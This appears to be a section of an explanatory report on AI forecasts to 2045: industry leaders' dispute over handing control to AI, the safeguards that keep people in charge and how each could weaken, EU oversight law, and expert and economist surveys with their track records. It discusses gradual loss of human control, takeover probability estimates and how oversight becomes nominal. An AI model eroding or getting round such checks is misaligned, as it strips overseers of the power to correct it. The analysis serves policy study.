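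### The argument among AI company leaders

Two weeks after Christiano's lectures, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should willingly give up control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

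Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made a similar point without naming Anthropic. Amodei replied on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei wanted AI to stay subject to democratic processes, and that he accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning while they built much the same products. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

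The leaders' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. They all sell automation and say that people should keep control, so what they build is better evidence than what they say. Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. That distinction is sound for one car or one benefit claim, but software that decides all 5,000 of an office's daily claims also sets much of its welfare policy, even though each decision is only a task.

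Some people in the industry think humans will hand power to AI whether or not that is desirable. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule but could see no other outcome. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, attacks this attitude in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay giving his own views, not the company's. In the lecture behind the essay, he argued that people who expected machines to displace everyone would have predicted far more unemployment by now, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The small effects on jobs so far support him. But he conceded that he could be wrong if AI-run companies begin to outcompete human-run ones, and that competition has hardly begun.

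### What keeps people in charge

People have several ways to keep control, and each could survive until 2045 or lose much of its force:

| Means of control | How it could hold | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shareholders can replace a company's managers, human or AI | Owners cannot judge what AI managers tell them, or a few people own nearly everything |
| Courts | Judges cancel unlawful automated decisions, as in Poland | A case takes years, while software makes millions of decisions |
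| Elections | Governments need votes even when they no longer need workers | Every party depends on the same AI advice and cannot draw up an alternative |
| Switching off | Operators keep a backup and practise using it | Stopping the software would also stop food, power or payments |
| Oversight rules | Regulators test whether human reviewers catch errors | Reviewers approve whatever they see |

The ability to switch systems off is the most vulnerable, because it weakens as people come to depend on them. A city could turn off its robotaxis tomorrow with little disruption, but not if they had replaced most cars and buses, even if the switch still worked. Airlines handle a similar problem by making pilots practise emergencies in simulators, often every six months. Governments could require similar drills at banks and power companies, but these would cost money every year and help only in an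 emergency.

Switching off an AI also requires someone to notice that something is wrong. In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the leading AI companies, with desks and company laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Companies can easily withdraw a voluntary promise, so a legal requirement would be better.

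The European Union has gone furthest in writing human control into law. Its AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When police use AI to identify someone from a distance, two people must normally confirm the match separately. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most of these uses.

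The oversight duty guarantees that someone can overrule the system, but not that anyone will have the time or knowledge to do so. In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. An official with two minutes per claim could formally comply with such a rule without affecting any decisions.

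A regulator could cheaply test whether officials are really overseeing the software by planting errors in the claims they check. If one claim in every 100 contained a planted error, an official who checked 250 claims a day would see about 50 planted errors in a month. Catching 45 would show that the oversight was real. If the official caught only five, that would show the office had already handed the decision to the software. It would also be a warning that staff were losing the skill to work without it.

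By 2045 AI will probably make most routine decisions about credit, benefits and hiring in rich countries, because it is cheaper and often better at them. Losing the means to reverse those decisions is a further step, which governments can prevent by paying to keep trained staff and working alternatives. If there is a 50% chance that AI makes most consequential decisions in some major country by then and, if it does, a 25% chance that people there can no longer readily reverse them, the probability of dominance by this gradual route alone is about 12%. Both inputs are judgements, but they make dominance in control plausible even without a sudden takeover.

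## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

Several groups have asked experts when machines will be able to do people's work, and the answers are decades apart. In November 2026, one team of forecasters gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three years earlier, AI researchers in a large survey gave even odds of automating every occupation by 2116. AI has improved a great deal since then, but much of the difference comes from who answered and how the question was asked.

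### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the 2030 forecast for driverless taxis, is the most detailed current survey. For this panel, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions the same computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

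*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey on AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% in 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

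Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year in which this would happen. They did not say when the system itself would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

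The 2050 date for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance moves the experts' even-odds date to about 2057. A straight line between the 2039 and 2050 figures gives a 39% chance of AGI by 2045 if it happens at all, or about 31% overall. On the panel's view, AGI by 2045 is plausible but not likely.

That forecast is less optimistic than the trend in task lengths, which suggested that AI could probably do most computer work by then. The panel's test is much stricter, since a system that beat nearly everyone in all but one office occupation would fail it. A panellist who expected AGI in 2035, but thought people would argue for seven years about whether it had arrived, should also have answered 2042. The question may never be settled, because the panel is a three-year project (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

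The definition also leaves out nurses, cooks and plumbers, so AGI in this sense would not by itself let machines do most of the world's work. The panel's broader question about AI's importance does not have this limit. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, including an 11% chance that its effect would be comparable to the rise of humans.

### What economists expect

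Economists expect even very capable AI to change employment slowly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Their paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. AI counts as having an ability only if it can use it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

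The table shows the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecast of American labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. Participation was 62.6% in 2025. The participation figures come from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

| Scenario | What machines can do by 2030 | Probability | Participation in 2050 |
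|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Nearly all software jobs that take five days; wash dishes as fast as people; drive anywhere | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 55.0% |

The first and last rows differ by only about four percentage points in 2050, although one describes a useful assistant and the other a machine that outperforms people at most tasks. In the rapid scenario, economists attributed about half of the fall from today's level, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. They were less sure of this forecast than of the others, with an 80% interval from 45.5% to 61%.

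But participation is a poor measure of who does the work. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the human share of tasks in the American private sector fell by more than two thirds between 1950 and 2023. Participation rose from about 59% to 63% over the same period, as women took paid jobs and new kinds of work appeared. Machines could therefore take over more than half of today's tasks while 55% of adults still had or wanted jobs, so the economists' forecast does not rule out machines dominating work.

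### Why the growth models disagree

The economists' growth forecasts are harder to reconcile with models of automated industry. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, a rate that would double it in 20 years. In Binder's emergency case, output doubles every 2.2 years once full automation is under way.

The disagreement comes partly from different starting assumptions. Binder assumes that machines already do every job in the growing industries, whereas in the rapid scenario machines are able to do most tasks but don't necessarily do them. Respondents could therefore expect laws, habits and the few tasks that still need humans to limit output. But they would also have to believe that twenty years is too short to remove most of these obstacles.

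Many did believe this, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey. Economists pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity, and to the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These economists were rejecting the growth models' premises that firms will use the machines soon after they can and that the supply of everything else can keep up.

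The modellers reject the economists' use of history because earlier machines always needed people to work with them, so the old growth rates are a poor guide to an economy in which robots supply the labour too. This argument is sound, but it applies only after machines have taken over nearly all of the necessary tasks. The economists' case is therefore stronger for the first ten years or so after machines capable of this appear, and weaker after that. If the rapid scenario came true in 2030, 2045 would fall between those two periods, when neither case is clearly stronger.

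AI experts in the same survey expected growth of 5.3% in the rapid scenario, which is higher than the economists' figure but far from explosive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a separate survey in which the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that rich economies would grow at least 10% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid. So even specialists who assume very capable machines mostly doubt the industrial explosion.

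Karger and colleagues found that experts made different long-run forecasts mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Experts may therefore keep disagreeing even as AI improves.

### Forecasts for the next ten years

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a public track record, has forecasts for nearer dates. The median forecast in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that American employment will be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Government projections that make no special allowance for AI show growth of about 3% over a decade, so AI may account for a gap of roughly 7 percentage points.

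Forecasters there also expect the average working week to shorten by about two hours by 2035. Together with the fall in employment, this would cut total hours worked by about 9%, assuming the current week is 38 hours. They expect robots to start displacing more warehouse workers by then, and unemployment among new graduates to nearly double. If employment kept falling at the pace forecast for 2030 to 2035, by 2045 it would be 11% below its 2025 level. That would be a serious social problem, but most people would still have jobs.

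The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects far faster change in what AI can do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

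These dates have moved a lot. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story of how superhuman AI might arrive, set in the single year they then considered most likely, although their median dates were later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one forecaster's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the most optimistic member gave a 50% chance of superhuman AI research before 2029, and three months later everyone in the group expected it in 2027.

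The group last changed its forecast mainly because METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. Under the group's most aggressive model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The group was right to change its forecast after such a surprise, but the model's large error over three months is a reason to be cautious about its predictions for the next fourteen.

Others have moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts who now think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected similar changes, including one by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. The institute's panel answered its AGI question six months before these revisions, so its next answers may well give earlier dates.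 All these dates concern what AI can do, and people would still have to build the robots and convert firms to use the technology.

### One question, two dates

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, gives the clearest evidence that a question's wording affects forecasts. Some estimated when machines working without help could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

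An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them of everything those jobs involve. Both questions were about feasibility, and AI Impacts told respondents to ignore adoption and tasks where being human matters in itself, such as serving on a jury.

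The form of the answer also changed the results. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, which tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The date for tasks was also thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, in 2022, so these dates are a very rough guide.

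Critics found two problems with a question the Forecasting Research Institute put to its panel in 2025. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like those in the Chicago paper, and panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030. The average expert said 23% would choose the rapid scenario, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who thinks that share is only slightly more likely than any other. The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

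The other complaint was that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress. It had robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, and panellists had no slower option. They only had to choose the closest match, so a pessimist could still answer, but calling such a world "slow" may have suggested that faster progress was normal.

Wording has its largest effect on small probabilities. In 2023 the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples such as death by lightning. This matters for forecasts about losing control of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's experts put the chance of AI playing a part in a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Christiano put the risk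 of an AI takeover at about 10% within a single year. Both forecasts could be right, because a takeover need not cause an immediate catastrophe, but the forecasters also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Twenty-year forecasts that have come due

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 computers still could not reliably recognise a chair in a photograph. Simon had seen programs prove theorems and play draughts, and assumed that similar methods would reproduce the rest of human ability. He did not foresee how much harder it would be to make machines see and move.

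Simon also made a less well-known forecast that people would stay employed even alongside such machines, because they would move to the work in which they were at the smallest disadvantage. American labour force participation rose from about 59% in 1965 to 65% in 1985, but this does not prove his theory, because the machines he expected had not been built.

Kurzweil judged that 86% of the 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) were correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, graded the predictions independently and rated fewer than half as true or mostly true. Many were vague enough to allow both verdicts. For example, if a prediction is that people will "commonly" use some device, a grader has to decide how many people that means.

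Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019. Volunteers rated only about a quarter as true or mostly true, and more than half as plainly false. The success rate was therefore roughly half as high for twenty-year forecasts as for ten-year ones. The record covers only one forecaster, who tends to make bold claims, and some of the predictions failed only because they were too early. Still, it is one of the few records of detailed technology forecasts made about as far ahead as 2045 is from 2026. Missed dates for driverless cars and connected devices are another reason to doubt confident timetables.

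### Recent forecasts have been too slow

Over the past few years, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many later forecasts with the results:

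| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
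| Most forecasters | No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Correct |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more optimistic than most. He blames his errors partly on assuming that test scores rise in a straight line. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and if it keeps doubling at that pace, it will soon go from 10% to 20%, not 12%. He also expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow towards the older trend, but it did not.

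Superforecasters usually do well by starting from how often similar things have happened before, but this works badly when change is accelerating. AI systems trained to forecast seem to share this weakness. They now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Yet in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium problems that year.

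The panel made a similar mistake about time horizons. In the spring of 2026, its median forecast was that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by December, but before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was about 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, so each doubling would have to take about three years, whereas recent doublings have taken months.

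Company leaders have been too optimistic, though not always by much. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached a verdict on five prominent predictions and found that only the one about the Olympiad had come true. One that failed was Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. AI was writing that share at his own company, Anthropic, by September 2026, about a year late. Todd suggests that what these leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to eighteen.

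In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton also wrongly predicted that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, and advised hospitals to stop training them. The software became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also talk to doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility. Forecasters have, by contrast, underestimated investment in robots. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* admits that its annual report, written by AI investors, expected investment in humanoids to fade, when it roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025. The investors may still be right that the robots are not yet useful.

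### How much weight a forecast for 2045 can bear

Since about 2022, forecasters have underestimated AI's ability at mental work but have been about right on jobs and growth. It is therefore reasonable to raise the panel's 31% probability of AGI by 2045, perhaps to more than 50%. There is no similar reason to raise forecasts of how fast AI will replace workers.

Superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions that had answers within a year or so, so their records are limited evidence for forecasts this far ahead. Nobody has a record on hundreds of nineteen-year questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the research began in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected Cold War analysts disagreed about even the most basic matters. AI experts are in much the same position now. Murphy and colleagues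 found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. Employees of AI companies know about unreleased models, but they chose their jobs partly because they expected AI to be important. Economists know how slowly firms change but may know less about what the newest systems can do. The Chicago survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for career length and region but could not adjust for interest in AI, which may have made people more willing to finish such a long survey. The job forecasts cover only the United States, while most of the workers machines would have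 to replace live in poorer countries.

A predicted date about twenty years away deserves some suspicion in itself. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI in 2012 and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date that near can still excite people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. This pattern is a reason to doubt anyone who chooses 2045 now because it sounds about right, though not Kurzweil and Vardi, who chose it when it was 40 and 33 years away.

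The surveys imply chances of very capable AI by 2045 that range from just under 20%, in the pooled survey of researchers, to well over half, for the AI Futures Project. All of them meet the one-in-ten threshold for plausible, so the outcome would still count as plausible even if any single survey were badly wrong. Whether the chance is above one half depends on which experts and which question wording one trusts.
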